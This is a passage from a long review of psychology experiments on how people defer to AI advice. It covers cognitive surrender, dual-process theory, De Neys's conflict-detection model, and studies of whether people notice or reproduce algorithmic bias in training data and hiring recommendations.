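| 30 seconds per puzzle | 32.6 | 71.3 | 12.1 |
| No payment or feedback | 42.4 | 77.2 | 26.8 |
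| Payment and feedback | 64.2 | 84.8 | 40.6 |

The time limit made people worse at the puzzles but did not clearly make them more dependent on the chatbot. They consulted it slightly less often and followed 72.3 percent of its wrong answers, versus 74.6 percent without the limit. When all the experiments were pooled, people under time pressure were more likely to follow a wrong answer than to correct it, but the estimate is very imprecise (odds ratio 3.19, 95 percent confidence interval 1.03 to 9.88). Typing a question and reading the reply takes up some of the 30 seconds, so the limit discouraged both thinking and consulting. When the chatbot was right, its help more than made up for the lost time.

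Payment and feedback had a clearer effect. People rejected 42.3 percent of the wrong answers they looked up, compared with 20.0 percent in the other group, and followed slightly more of the correct ones (92.2 against 87.6 percent). The default account predicts this for people who have a reason to check. Shaw and Nave conclude that the combination restores some deliberate thinking without making people less willing to follow good advice.

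But payment and feedback also raised accuracy by about 22 points when people worked without the chatbot. Among all participants in the third experiment, accuracy when the chatbot was wrong rose by only 15 points, from 30.7 to 45.5 percent. A wrong chatbot lowered accuracy, compared with working alone, by about 12 points in the group without payment and feedback and by about 19 points in the group with them. People probably rejected more wrong answers because they solved more of the puzzles themselves, not because they were better protected against the chatbot. The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback was responsible.

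### Cognitive surrender and System 3

Shaw and Nave call the adoption of an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person delegates part of a task but stays in charge, as when using a calculator. They argue that older theories cannot describe surrender properly because those theories assume that all thinking happens in the brain. Their "Tri-System Theory" therefore adds System 3, meaning reasoning that takes place outside the person, in an AI. The theory distinguishes several routes from a question to an answer, besides mixed ones:

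| Route | Steps |
|---|---|
| Intuition | Question, System 1, answer |
| Deliberation | Question, System 1, conflict or doubt, System 2, answer |
| Offloading | Question, own thinking, AI, own thinking, answer |
| Surrender | Question, brief System 1, AI, answer |
| Autopilot | Question, AI, answer |

The experiments recorded whether people opened the chatbot, what they answered and how confident they were, but did not observe these routes. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, the researchers counted following it as surrender (73.2 percent of cases) and replacing its answer with the correct one as offloading (19.7 percent). In the remaining 7.1 percent, people rejected the wrong answer but gave another wrong one.

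These labels describe results rather than ways of thinking. Someone who spends two minutes on the chatbot's explanation of a wrong answer and finds it convincing is labelled as surrendering. Someone who copies a correct answer without reading the question gets no label, although the theory defines this as surrender. Someone who rejects the chatbot's answer and solves the puzzle alone is labelled as offloading, despite having offloaded hardly anything.

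*AI as Part of Self* (2026) describes a rival extension of two-system theory, called "System 0", which places AI before intuition instead of after deliberation. In this account, AI shapes what people see and attend to before they consciously think about it, as a recommendation system does. The two proposals mostly describe different uses of AI, so both could be right. But that also suggests that the system numbers are labels for a diagram rather than discoveries about how the mind works.

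### Whether ordinary deference is enough

A simpler explanation is that people believed ChatGPT was usually right and did not think its answers were worth checking. This also predicts higher confidence, since people should feel surer after hearing from an adviser they trust. It predicts that people who trust AI more will follow more of its wrong answers and that better reasoners will follow fewer, and the first experiment found both. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be sensible, or even the best policy, when the AI is the better judge.

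Shaw and Nave also used their third experiment to test the simpler explanation, that people follow an AI mainly because they think it is accurate. If so, feedback that reveals its errors should weaken this deference. People with payment and feedback did follow fewer wrong answers, as this explanation predicts, but Shaw and Nave stress that surrender persisted, since these people still followed more than half of the wrong answers they looked up.

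That persistence is weak evidence against ordinary deference, because six puzzles provide very little feedback. Suppose someone believes that ChatGPT gets 90 percent of such puzzles right, as firmly as if they had seen it answer 18 out of 20 correctly. If they then see it get three right and three wrong, their tally becomes 21 out of 26, or 81 percent. That is still well above the 64 percent that people with payment and feedback scored without the chatbot, so a sensible person who could not solve a puzzle would still follow ChatGPT's answer.

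Jones and colleagues tested the effect of feedback more directly in their third experiment, with 420 students. The AI adviser had been right on either all four earlier questions or none. On the fifth, it contradicted a correct answer that students were, on average, 95 percent sure of. Some students talked with the AI, and others saw only a one-line hint that named its answer. The table shows how many gave up their correct answer.

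| Form of advice | Correct answers shown after each question? | Adviser always right before | Adviser always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint | No | 19% | 16% |

Students quickly learned which adviser to ignore when they received feedback, but without it, an adviser that had always been wrong did at least as well as one that had always been right. This fits the default account, in which the default stands until there is evidence against it. Jones and colleagues also found that trust in an AI adviser generally started high and fell when feedback exposed mistakes, as we would expect of a default.

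On the main measure, a good record helped the one-line hint about as much as it helped the conversation. Jones and colleagues note that this fits a simpler explanation, in which people learn how often a cue has been correct. People would learn how far to trust a barometer in the same way, and no one proposes a separate mental system to explain that.

The conversations were much more persuasive than the hints, changing 42 percent of answers against 17 percent overall. If people surrendered merely because an answer came from an AI, the hint should have worked nearly as well. The arguments evidently mattered, even though they were arguments for a wrong answer. (The instructions called the source of the hint "experimental", which may have put some students off.)

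Evidence that people treat an AI differently from a human adviser they consider equally accurate would support a separate System 3. In a fourth experiment, people sided with GPT-5 in 83 percent of conversations and with a human adviser in 65 percent. But the AI wrote messages about four times as long and used mathematics in 59 percent of conversations, compared with 13 percent for the humans. Participants were not told which kind of adviser they had, and those who mistook a human for an AI were about as hard to persuade as those who did not. The AI's advantage may therefore have come from better arguments.

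One result from the same experiment is harder to explain away. An AI adviser that had always been right changed 90 percent of final answers, compared with 55 percent for one that had been right half the time. The same difference in accuracy mattered little for human advisers (51 versus 45 percent), although it was just as informative. Jones and colleagues suggest two explanations, neither of which requires a third system: people may expect machines to be more consistent, or the human advisers may have been unable to explain even correct answers well.

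### When the AI is almost always wrong

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) report five experiments that asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. People could always decline to answer. The researchers tried to rule out reasonable deference by using advice from an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got almost all of the questions wrong.

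In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36 percent of the questions without the AI and 6 percent with it. When the researchers later displayed the advice automatically, people declined 35 percent without the AI and 1 percent with it. In the groups with no money at stake, access to the AI reduced correct answers from 27.5 to 9.2 percent. Confidence rose from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale in the one experiment that measured it.

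A person can reasonably follow advice that turns out to be wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that participants were not sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, but the participants did not know the tool was unreliable, and looking up a film detail is a natural use for an AI. When the researchers tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the models often answered all but the hardest correctly.

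The payments in three of the experiments allow a rough check of whether participants answered too readily. Some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so they could expect to gain from answering only if they thought they were more than 50 percent likely to be right. With the AI, their average confidence was 73.5, so given that confidence, it made sense to answer nearly every question. Without it, their average confidence was 37.7, yet they still answered 79 percent of the questions. Averages hide a lot of variation, but these figures suggest that people answered too readily when they didn't have the AI. When they did have it, their mistake, if they made one, was trusting it as much as they did.

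Trust can't be the full explanation, because paying people for correct answers also changed how they used identical advice. They asked for it less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in the fourth experiment) and got more answers right when it was available. People who simply believed the AI would have had no reason to behave differently when a correct answer was worth 10 cents. Most likely they had doubts all along but thought them worth acting on only when an error cost them money. Both the default account and the resource-rational model would predict this.

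### Surrender outside the laboratory

Researchers have begun to apply the idea of surrender to everyday behaviour, where thinking is even harder to observe. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and the knowledge they gained. It interprets this as cognitive surrender across a whole population, because calculators and search engines saved time without a similar loss of knowledge. The comparison is suggestive, but the loss of knowledge shows only that students practised less, which could also happen if they deliberately chose to have a chatbot do their homework.

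In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), software engineering students described giving up their judgement over what the AI was doing. Standard survey questions had not detected this, and it emerged only when students described their experience in their own words. A questionnaire that shows no surrender may therefore have included the wrong questions. Students' own accounts are also limited, because people who accepted an answer without noticing could not report it.

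### Whether there are two kinds of thinking at all

The default account assumes that fast and slow thinking differ in kind. Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul argued in 2009 that the evidence does not establish this. Two-system theories combine several contrasts, such as fast and slow, automatic and controlled, and unconscious and conscious. Keren and Schul saw little proof that these contrasts coincide or that the supposed systems can work independently, and they found many of the theories too vague to test.

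David Melnikoff and John Bargh argued in 2018 that the features attributed to each system don't reliably occur together. For example, a practised typist types quickly and with little effort, which fits System 1, but also on purpose and with the ability to stop, which fits System 2. If features of the two systems can mix like this, the speed with which someone accepted an algorithm's output doesn't tell us whether they did so unconsciously or could have done otherwise.

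Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer argued in 2011 that intuitive and deliberate judgements both follow rules, and sometimes the same ones. For example, one person may apply the rule "the machine is usually right" without thinking, while another may adopt it after checking the machine's record for a year. Both will accept the same outputs, including the wrong ones.

Evans and Stanovich replied to the earlier critics in 2013 by narrowing the theory's claims, so they define the two types by dependence on working memory rather than by speed. They also distinguished the types from styles of deliberate thinking, which vary by degree. One person may reason more carefully than another, but this does not show that reasoning and intuition are the same thing. In support, they cited evidence that time limits and extra mental tasks impair reasoning but not intuitive answers. In 2018, they and three colleagues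 similarly replied to Melnikoff and Bargh that modern theories do not require all the features to occur together.

The reply preserves the distinction but makes it harder to apply to algorithms. Under this definition, neither a wrong answer nor one copied from a chatbot shows that System 2 was inactive. A direct test would give people a second task to occupy their working memory and see whether they accept more wrong outputs. Neither Shaw and Nave's experiments nor the later chatbot experiments included such a test.

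Gradual results don't settle the dispute either. When Rastogi and her colleagues gave people more time to predict students' grades, disagreement with the AI's reversed predictions rose by about 1 percentage point per second. The average could rise smoothly because thinking varies by degree, or because each person switches abruptly from one kind of thinking to another and different people switch at different moments.

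If System 1 and System 2 differed only in degree, as low and high elaboration do in Petty and Cacioppo's model, people would still accept most outputs that gave them no reason for doubt. They would also still check more when errors were serious and they knew the subject. But designers could not "activate System 2" like a switch, and there would be no sharp line between surrender and offloading. Even if the two systems are distinct, activating System 2 would not guarantee appropriate reliance, since people can think hard about an output and still rely on it too much.

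Algorithmic bias is a problem on either view, because single cases do not reveal it and so nothing prompts the person to check.

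## Detecting an error without being aware of it

Someone who accepts a chatbot's wrong answer may have noticed nothing wrong, or may have felt a doubt too faint to act on. Two-system theorists disagree about which is more common. On the older view, found in Kahneman's work, people monitor their intuitions loosely and miss that a wrong answer conflicts with something they know. The psychologist Wim De Neys and his colleagues argue that people often register the conflict but can't say what it is. A design that encourages people to act on their doubts could help only those who have registered the conflict.

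### One description, two sets of numbers

De Neys, Cromheeke and Osman (2011) used problems like this one in *Biased but in Doubt*. A psychologist has written descriptions of 995 women and 5 men and picks one description at random. It says that Jo is 23, is finishing an engineering degree, and spends Friday nights out with friends, listening to loud music and drinking beer. Is Jo more likely to be a man or a woman?

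Most people say "a man", because the description fits a stereotype. But the women outnumber the men by 199 to 1, so "a woman" is the better answer unless the description is at least 199 times as common among men as among women.

This is a conflict problem, because the description suggests "a man" but most of the sample are women. The no-conflict version differs only in having 995 men and 5 women, so the description and the numbers both suggest "a man". Someone who ignores the numbers should respond to both versions in the same way. If people answer "a man" to both but are slower or less sure on the conflict problem, the numbers must have affected them.

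People's own explanations rarely show this effect. When De Neys and Glumicic asked people to think aloud, those who gave the stereotyped answer hardly ever mentioned the numbers, which seemed to support the lax-monitoring view. Other measures suggested that people did detect the conflict. Even those who answered conflict problems wrongly took longer over them, and showed more bodily arousal and more activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a brain region that researchers associate with detecting conflict. But brain activity might be a by-product that doesn't influence what people think, so De Neys and colleagues also measured confidence.

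The researchers gave 247 psychology students three conflict problems and three no-conflict problems, and asked how sure they were of each answer, from 0 to 100 percent. The students got 95 percent of the no-conflict problems right but only 20 percent of the conflict problems. Their confidence was about 10 percent lower on the conflict problems, and the drop was the same when the researchers counted only wrong answers. The drop also appeared on the first problem each student solved, so it did not depend on working out the trick after seeing several problems.

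A second experiment gave 147 students a different kind of problem. One described Bill as punctual, unimaginative and good at mathematics, and asked whether he was more likely to play in a rock band or to be an accountant who plays in a rock band. The second cannot be more likely, because it can be true only if the first is, but students got only 24 percent of such problems right. Confidence was again about 10 percent lower than on no-conflict versions, although the comparison of first problems just missed statistical significance.

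Among teenagers, the drop was about 10 percent at age 16 but only 4 percent at age 13. De Neys and colleagues attribute the difference to the brain's conflict monitoring, which is still developing at 13. Younger teenagers have also had less practice with proportions, so they may have had less knowledge for the stereotype to conflict with.

A confidence rating is a conscious report, so these students were aware of some doubt. The claim that people cannot explain the doubt comes mainly from the think-aloud studies. Students in the confidence experiments were not asked why they were unsure.

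### Correct answers without time to think

If people can register a conflict without deliberating, some knowledge of the correct answer must come to mind quickly. Researchers test this by asking people to answer the same problem twice. People give the first answer under a short deadline, while holding something else in memory, or both. They then see the problem again and can take as long as they like.

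*Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) reviews experiments in which people who ended up right had usually been right the first time, including on puzzles like the bat and ball. If correct answers required System 2, most of these people would have started out wrong. In a large study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll, limiting people's ability to deliberate lowered their accuracy on a range of classic problems only from 62 to 52 percent. People who answered wrongly also remained sensitive to conflict under these limits.

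A deadline can't guarantee that nobody deliberates. Two-system theories don't specify how many seconds or how much mental load separates intuition from deliberation, so a defender of the older view can always say that people deliberated briefly. De Neys concedes this. The results are still hard to reconcile with any theory in which the correct answer normally comes late and takes effort.

### Why people might be less sure

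Lower confidence shows that the numbers affected people, but not that they sensed a mistake. Suppose a student believes that Jo's description is 400 times as common among men as among women. With 5 men and 995 women, the odds that Jo is a man are about 2 to 1, so the student should answer "a man" with 67 percent confidence. With 995 men and 5 women, the odds are almost 80,000 to 1, and the student should be nearly certain. The student is less confident on the conflict problem because they have weighed the evidence, and given what they believe about the description, they have made no error. De Neys and colleagues recognise that their results also fit this "weighing view".

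The effect may also depend on unusually lopsided numbers. *Conflict detection in dual-process theory*, a University of Waterloo thesis, notes that a ratio of 995 to 5, or 199 to 1, is much more extreme than the ratios in most research on this kind of mistake. Across five experiments with different ratios, the extreme ratios fully accounted for the extra time people took before giving a stereotyped answer. The skewed program in the opening example made false alarms nine times as often in group A as in group B, a serious bias but much less conspicuous than 199 to 1.

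People may also not be using the rule the experimenter has in mind. Kosourikhina and Handley (2025), in *Conflict detection with invalid inferences*, discuss this argument: all flowers need water, roses need water, therefore roses are flowers. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, as becomes obvious when "humans" replaces "roses". An experimenter would classify the rose argument as a conflict problem, because belief and logic disagree. But many people think the conclusion does follow, perhaps because the words in the premises and the conclusion match. They would feel no conflict over roses and a strong one over humans, the reverse of what the experimenter expects. Earlier studies have found such reversals, with people faster or more confident on the supposed conflict problems. Kosourikhina and Handley therefore doubt that these intuitions have much to do with logic.

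A simpler possibility is that some wrong answers come from misunderstanding the problem, a published criticism that *Conflict Detection and Logical Complexity* mentions. People who misread the question have no correct answer in mind to suppress.

Averages also hide differences between people. An average drop in confidence of 10 percent could mean that everyone felt slightly less sure, or that a third of people felt 30 percent less sure and the rest noticed nothing. In the second case, the lax-monitoring view would be right about most people. De Neys's own review cites some experiments that found no sign of conflict detection.

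### Two intuitions in competition

De Neys's later model tries to explain how a person could detect a conflict before starting to deliberate. Older theories often assumed that System 2 monitors System 1 and intervenes when the two disagree. He objects that System 2 could detect a disagreement only if it had already worked out its own answer. He proposes that System 1 can produce both answers. Through schooling and practice, a rule that once took effort to apply becomes automatic, and its answer then competes with the tempting one.

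Each intuition has a strength between 0 and 1, and the person's uncertainty *U* depends on how close the two strengths are:

*U = 1 − |strength of first intuition − strength of second intuition|*

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts. When *U* reaches a threshold, the person begins to deliberate. The table applies the formula to the bat-and-ball puzzle, with invented strengths and a threshold of 0.6.

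| Strength of "10 cents" | Strength of "5 cents" | *U* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Answers "10 cents" with little doubt |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Answers "10 cents" with some doubt |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Starts to deliberate |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | Answers "5 cents" straight away |

The second row describes the students in the confidence experiments, who felt some doubt but did not correct themselves. Deliberation changes the strengths, and it stops when *U* falls below the threshold again. Deliberation may not lead to the right answer, because people may spend the time looking for reasons to keep the tempting one.

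The model has narrowed the disagreement, since Evans and Stanovich, whose earlier work De Neys criticises, have also accepted that System 1 can produce such answers. But psychologists commenting on it in the same journal raised several problems. Newman and Thompson (2023), in *Not feeling right about uncertainty monitoring*, argue that De Neys neglected existing research on how people monitor their own reasoning, which already addresses what makes them start and stop deliberating. In that research, people think more when an answer comes with a weak "feeling of rightness". De Neys replies that this still leaves unexplained why the answer feels less right.

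In *Conflict paradigms cannot reveal competence*, Feiman compares the experiments to studying how people walk by chaining weights to their ankles. If a walker falls, we learn about the effect of the weights but little about normal walking. Similarly, problems that set a stereotype against a ratio reveal little about how people handle ratios when no stereotype interferes.

In a comment on De Neys's model, David Grüning and Joachim Krueger pointed out that several intuitions may support the same answer, and that the model does not specify whether their strengths add up. De Neys agreed that this is an open question. It matters for reliance on algorithms because an algorithm's output may support an answer that a person already finds tempting.

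Lee and Morewedge used anchoring as a test. People who consider a wider range of values are more uncertain and so should deliberate more, but their answers are no more accurate. De Neys replied that they may have deliberated to justify the anchored answer, and that researchers should look at response times as well as accuracy. This defence is reasonable, but it means that the accuracy of an answer cannot show whether the person deliberated.

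Nobody has established how to calculate *U*. In the basic formula, two intuitions with strengths of 0.1 create as much uncertainty as two with strengths of 0.9. De Neys suggests multiplying the result by both strengths, which would give 0.01 for the weak pair and 0.81 for the strong pair. With this change, a vague suspicion about an algorithm would rarely make anyone stop to think. He also accepts that the threshold may differ between people, perhaps with their need for cognition.

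### What a biased output would have to conflict with

A conflict arises only if the output clashes with something else that comes to mind. A wrong answer to a puzzle may clash with the right answer or a familiar rule. For algorithmic bias to create a conflict, a person needs to know how the program treats people in another group and believe that the two groups should receive the same treatment, neither of which they can learn from a single output.

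De Neys accepts that people who have had no chance to make a rule automatic can reach its answer only by deliberating. Few people have practised comparing a program's error rates between groups. His model and the lax-monitoring view therefore both predict that a person who sees a single biased output will register no error.

The views differ only when the comparison is easy to make. Suppose a recruiter sees two nearly identical applications side by side, and the software recommends the man and rejects the woman. Most adults know the principle of treating like cases alike well enough for it to come to mind quickly. The possible results are then:

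| What the recruiter registers | Speed and confidence when accepting the recommendation | What the recruiter says afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The same as for an even-handed recommendation | Nothing seemed wrong |
| A conflict, but only implicitly | Slower or less confident | Perhaps "I wasn't sure", without mentioning gender |
| The unequal treatment | Possibly slower, but not necessarily less confident | The software treated the woman differently |

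The third row does not require low confidence, because people who resolve a conflict may feel sure again. In the first experiment by De Neys and colleagues, the few students who correctly answered "a woman" to problems like Jo's were about as confident as students who had solved a no-conflict problem. A researcher who measured only confidence could therefore mistake someone who had identified the bias for someone who had missed it.

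If the recruiter already associates the job with men, a recommendation biased toward men agrees with a strong intuition. In De Neys's model, this widens the gap in strength between the competing intuitions and reduces uncertainty. The recruiters most likely to accept a biased recommendation would then also be the least likely to feel uneasy about it. Likewise, a fair recommendation that contradicts their stereotype could make them hesitate.

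Even people who are good at sensing individual mistakes may not sense a bias. The skewed program makes 20 mistakes in each group, mostly false alarms in group A and mostly misses in group B. Someone who feels a twinge of doubt about half of these mistakes will feel 10 twinges for each group. Nine of the ten in group A concern people the program rated too high, and nine of the ten in group B concern people it rated too low. But if they only feel that "something is off", their experience is the same for both groups, because the kind of implicit signal De Neys describes doesn't include the direction of each mistake or a count by group.

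### Signs of detection when people use AI

Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments with ChatGPT offer an indirect test. People rejected its wrong answers more often than its correct ones, so some could tell the difference. Yet confidence was not reliably lower among people who had received more wrong answers. At first sight, this suggests that those who accepted the wrong answers had not noticed the errors.

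But De Neys's model does not clearly predict lower confidence here, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people already found tempting. Suppose the chatbot's support adds 0.2 to the strength of whichever answer it gives, a possibility that Grüning and Krueger proposed. For the person in the second row of the bat-and-ball table, hearing "10 cents" would change the strengths to 1.0 and 0.3 and lower uncertainty from 0.5 to 0.3. Hearing "5 cents" would change them to 0.8 and 0.5 and raise uncertainty to 0.7, which is above the threshold. The wrong answer would reassure this person, while the correct one would make them stop and think. After thinking, they might accept "5 cents" and feel confident again, leaving little difference in the final ratings.

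Comparing people who received more wrong answers with people who received fewer is also less sensitive than comparing each person's confidence across puzzles. In a fairer test, researchers would include wrong answers that nobody finds tempting, such as "20 cents", and compare how quickly and confidently the same people accept right and wrong answers. They would also need to analyse people who accept the wrong answers separately, since those who reject them have clearly detected something.

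Eye tracking could provide another measure. Ma, Yue and Li (2026), in *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education*, recorded where 96 students looked while they worked on a problem about the rules for online purchases and then on a similar one. They assigned a third to ChatGPT, a third to ordinary web search and a third to both, and told everyone to check relevant claims.

| Measure | ChatGPT only | Web search only | Both |
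|---|---|---|---|
| Share of viewing time spent on source information | 11.8% | 22.7% | 27.9% |
| Students who tried to check a claim against another source | 25.0% | 68.8% | 78.1% |
| Students who revised an answer | 31.3% | 59.4% | 78.1% |
| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | 4.18 | 3.42 | 3.74 |

Students with only ChatGPT trusted their tool the most and checked the least. Ma and colleagues suggest that fluent answers encourage quick acceptance, as two-system theories would predict. But these students could not open outside web pages. They could look only at the sources ChatGPT displayed, if any, and checking a claim meant asking ChatGPT for a second source. Some of the difference in gaze must therefore come from what was on the screen rather than how carefully students thought.

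The experiment also did not vary whether ChatGPT's answers were right, so it measures source checking, not error detection. Researchers could look for implicit detection in students' gaze by inserting a false statement into the ChatGPT answers that some students read and leaving the rest of the text unchanged. Students who looked longer at the false statement, but accepted it and later reported nothing odd, would fit De Neys's view. But a longer look might only mean that the statement was harder to read, so the true and false versions would have to be equally easy to read.

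None of these experiments measured whether people detect an algorithm's bias between groups without being aware of it. De Neys and colleagues used reasoning problems, Shaw and Nave used puzzles with no groups in them, and Ma and colleagues studied how students checked sources. The idea that people sense algorithmic bias without being able to report it is therefore a conjecture.

The even and skewed programs from the opening example would suit a test of this, because they are equally accurate. Researchers could give some people outputs from the even program and others outputs from the skewed one, include some identical cases with identical labels in both, and record how quickly and confidently people accept those labels. They would then ask everyone whether the program had treated the groups differently. If people with the skewed program became slower or less sure but reported no difference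 between the groups, they would have detected something about its pattern of errors without being able to say what it was.

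## Whether people notice that an algorithm is biased

A single output rarely reveals that a program treats two groups differently, as the even and skewed programs showed. Even someone who compares outputs for the two groups may need a great many to notice the difference.

Suppose a tool recommends 60 percent of the applicants in one group and 40 percent in another, although the groups are equally qualified. Each decision can look sensible, because the tool also rejects many people from the favoured group and recommends many from the other. A recruiter who sees ten applicants from each group will see, on average, six recommendations for the favoured group and four for the other. But with so few applicants, about one recruiter in four will, by chance, see the tool recommend at least as many people from the disfavoured group as from the favoured one.

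To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this tool's bias, a statistician using a test with a 5 percent false positive rate would need about 94 applicants per group and a record of every outcome. A recruiter working from memory would need more applicants, and would also need a reason to start counting outcomes.

People can sometimes avoid the counting by looking at the examples a program learned from, or by comparing two people who differ only in their group. Researchers have tested both methods.

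### Looking at what the program learned from

Algorithmic bias often starts in the training data, the examples from which a program learns. People who see that the examples are lopsided could therefore notice the bias before the program has made any decisions. Cheng Chen, Eunchae Jang and S. Shyam Sundar tested whether they do in three online experiments with 769 participants, reported in *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025).

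Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* reports that researchers built 12 versions of a prototype that recognises emotions in faces and showed participants photographs from its training data. In the first experiment, the happy faces were mostly white and the sad faces mostly Black, so a program could learn to treat race as a sign of emotion. The second experiment left a group out, for example by including only white faces in both categories. The third had five versions: happy white and sad Black faces, the reverse, only white faces, only Black faces, and a set in which race and emotion were unrelated. Most participants in the first two experiments were white, while the third had equal numbers of Black and white participants.

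The researchers asked participants whether the system treated every racial group equally, and in all three experiments most reported no bias. Participants generally began to report it only when they saw the system read white people's expressions well and Black people's badly. In the third experiment, Black participants were more likely than white participants to report bias, often only when the unhappy faces were Black. Sundar was surprised that people missed the link between race and emotion even when he thought it was obvious.

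However, participants saw a set of photographs but had to judge how the system treats people. To answer that the system was unequal, they had to notice that the sad faces were Black, know that a program can learn such a link, expect it to misread Black people as a result, and regard that as unequal treatment. Someone who noticed the pattern but assumed that the engineers would correct for it gave the same answer as someone who missed it. The experiments show that people rarely conclude from lopsided examples that a system is unfair, but they don't show how many people missed the imbalance.

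The difference between Black and white participants is ambiguous for the same reason. Black participants may have looked more closely, or white participants may have seen the same pattern and thought it harmless. A set of happy Black faces and sad white faces links race to emotion just as strongly as a set of sad Black faces and happy white faces. But Black participants objected mainly to the unhappy Black faces, which suggests that they were reacting to an unflattering portrayal of their own group more than to a flaw in the data.

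A clearer test would be to ask people both what share of the sad faces were Black, to see whether they had noticed the pattern, and how the system would classify a smiling Black person, to see whether they understood the pattern's consequences.

People do respond to some features of training data. *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024) describes an experiment with 597 people, who expected more fairness and reported more trust when they saw signs of racial diversity in the data or among the people who had labelled it. But diversity is an unreliable sign of fairness. The photographs in Chen's first experiment included both Black and white people, so someone who checked only that both groups were present would have found nothing wrong.

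### Equal applicants with unequal scores

In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) let 260 German-speaking participants compare similar people directly. Participants assessed eight applicants for a management job and eight for a software developer job. They saw each applicant's photograph, name, age and qualifications, along with a score from 0 to 100 that supposedly came from a hiring algorithm. They could change the scores before seeing the algorithm's two finalists.

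The researchers had invented pairs of equally qualified applicants. Half of the participants saw nearly identical scores within each pair. The other half saw applicants with Turkish names score 10 points lower than their German counterparts and never become finalists.

Afterwards, participants said whether they thought the algorithm had been biased in favour of German applicants. With the biased algorithm, 54 of 130 people (42 percent) said yes. With the fair one, 15 of 130 (12 percent) did, which gives some idea of how many people will report a bias whether or not there is one. The bias itself therefore accounts for yes answers from about 30 percent of the people who encountered it. Even this may overstate how many would have noticed the bias unprompted, because the question told them which bias to look for.

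Participants nevertheless corrected some of the unfairness. Judging by the published averages, they removed about 4 points of the 10-point gap that the researchers had created between equally qualified German and Turkish applicants. Yet people who made larger changes to the scores were no more likely to report the bias. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach suggest that some people either corrected scores that did not match an applicant's qualifications without realising that the errors all ran in one direction, or detected the bias only implicitly.

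Alternatively, the researchers' measure may have been too crude. It added up the changes to all applicants' scores, so someone who marked everybody down would seem to have corrected a lot. People who saw the biased scores did mark down some applicants who had no Turkish counterpart.

The list of finalists seems to have been more revealing than the scores. In the management round, 52 percent of people dissatisfied with the biased algorithm's finalists reported the bias, compared with 23 percent of those who were satisfied. For the software job, the figures were 55 and 25 percent. An absence of Turkish finalists may be easier to notice than a series of slightly low scores, but people who had already noticed the bias would also have been more likely to object to the finalists.

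People with more negative feelings towards Turkish people reported the bias less often. De Neys's model would predict this, since a biased output would agree with what these people already felt. But the relationship was weak. A statistical model that used those feelings to predict who had reported a bias was right for 73.5 percent of participants, the same as guessing that nobody had. The analysis also included people who had seen the fair algorithm and were therefore correct to report no bias.

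### Following biased hiring recommendations

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, measured what people do with biased recommendations, whether or not they notice the bias. The team, mostly from the University of Washington, analysed 1,526 hiring decisions by 528 people in the United States.

In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant chose that person. Since three choices cannot be divided equally between two groups, every remaining decision favoured one group.

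Participants completed one round without AI and then three with simulated AI recommendations. One set of recommendations was neutral, one moderately favoured a racial group, and one included every qualified candidate from that group and nobody from the other. The researchers based the moderate bias on how real language models had ranked similar CVs. The table shows the estimated chance that a participant chose more white candidates than candidates from the other group.

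| AI recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favoured white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately favoured the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Only the other group | 9% | 14% |

Participants showed no clear racial preference when they received no recommendations or neutral ones. They favoured each group about as often as the AI did when its recommendations were moderately biased, and came close to matching it when they were severely biased.

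The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that people followed the severe bias around 90 percent of the time rather than nearly always. It concludes that even if people can recognise AI bias, their awareness is not strong enough to cancel it out. But Wilson and colleagues analysed ratings of how good and how important the recommendations were, not of whether they favoured a race. People may have departed from the recommendations simply because they preferred another CV.

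They also had little chance to recognise the bias, because each person saw only one round with severely biased recommendations. If a fair program picked two of the four qualified candidates at random, both would come from the same racial group a third of the time, so one such round would not be good evidence that the program was biased.

Participants also gave up nothing by following the recommendations. The candidates were equally good, and the rules required participants to favour one group, so they could reasonably let the AI decide which. The experiment shows how people with no clear racial preference of their own can pass on a program's bias, but it does not show that they would reject a better candidate because the program did.

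People may resist an AI's bias more easily when it matches a common stereotype. Severe bias was stereotypical when the AI recommended only white candidates for high-status jobs or only non-white candidates for low-status jobs. Among people who considered the recommendations unimportant, this bias changed decisions by 4 percentage points on average, while equally severe bias that contradicted the stereotypes changed them by 49 points. Wilson and colleagues think the stereotypical bias was more obvious. This analysis was exploratory, and people gave their opinions of the AI only after making their decisions.

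Before choosing candidates, some participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people connect racial groups with high or low status. Those who took it tended to make stereotypical choices less often, by about 13 percentage points. The evidence is mixed, since the overall analysis found a statistically significant effect but none of the individual comparisons did. Their test scores did not predict their decisions, so if the effect is real, it may be because taking the test made them realize the experiment was about race.

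### Repeating an algorithm's errors after it has gone

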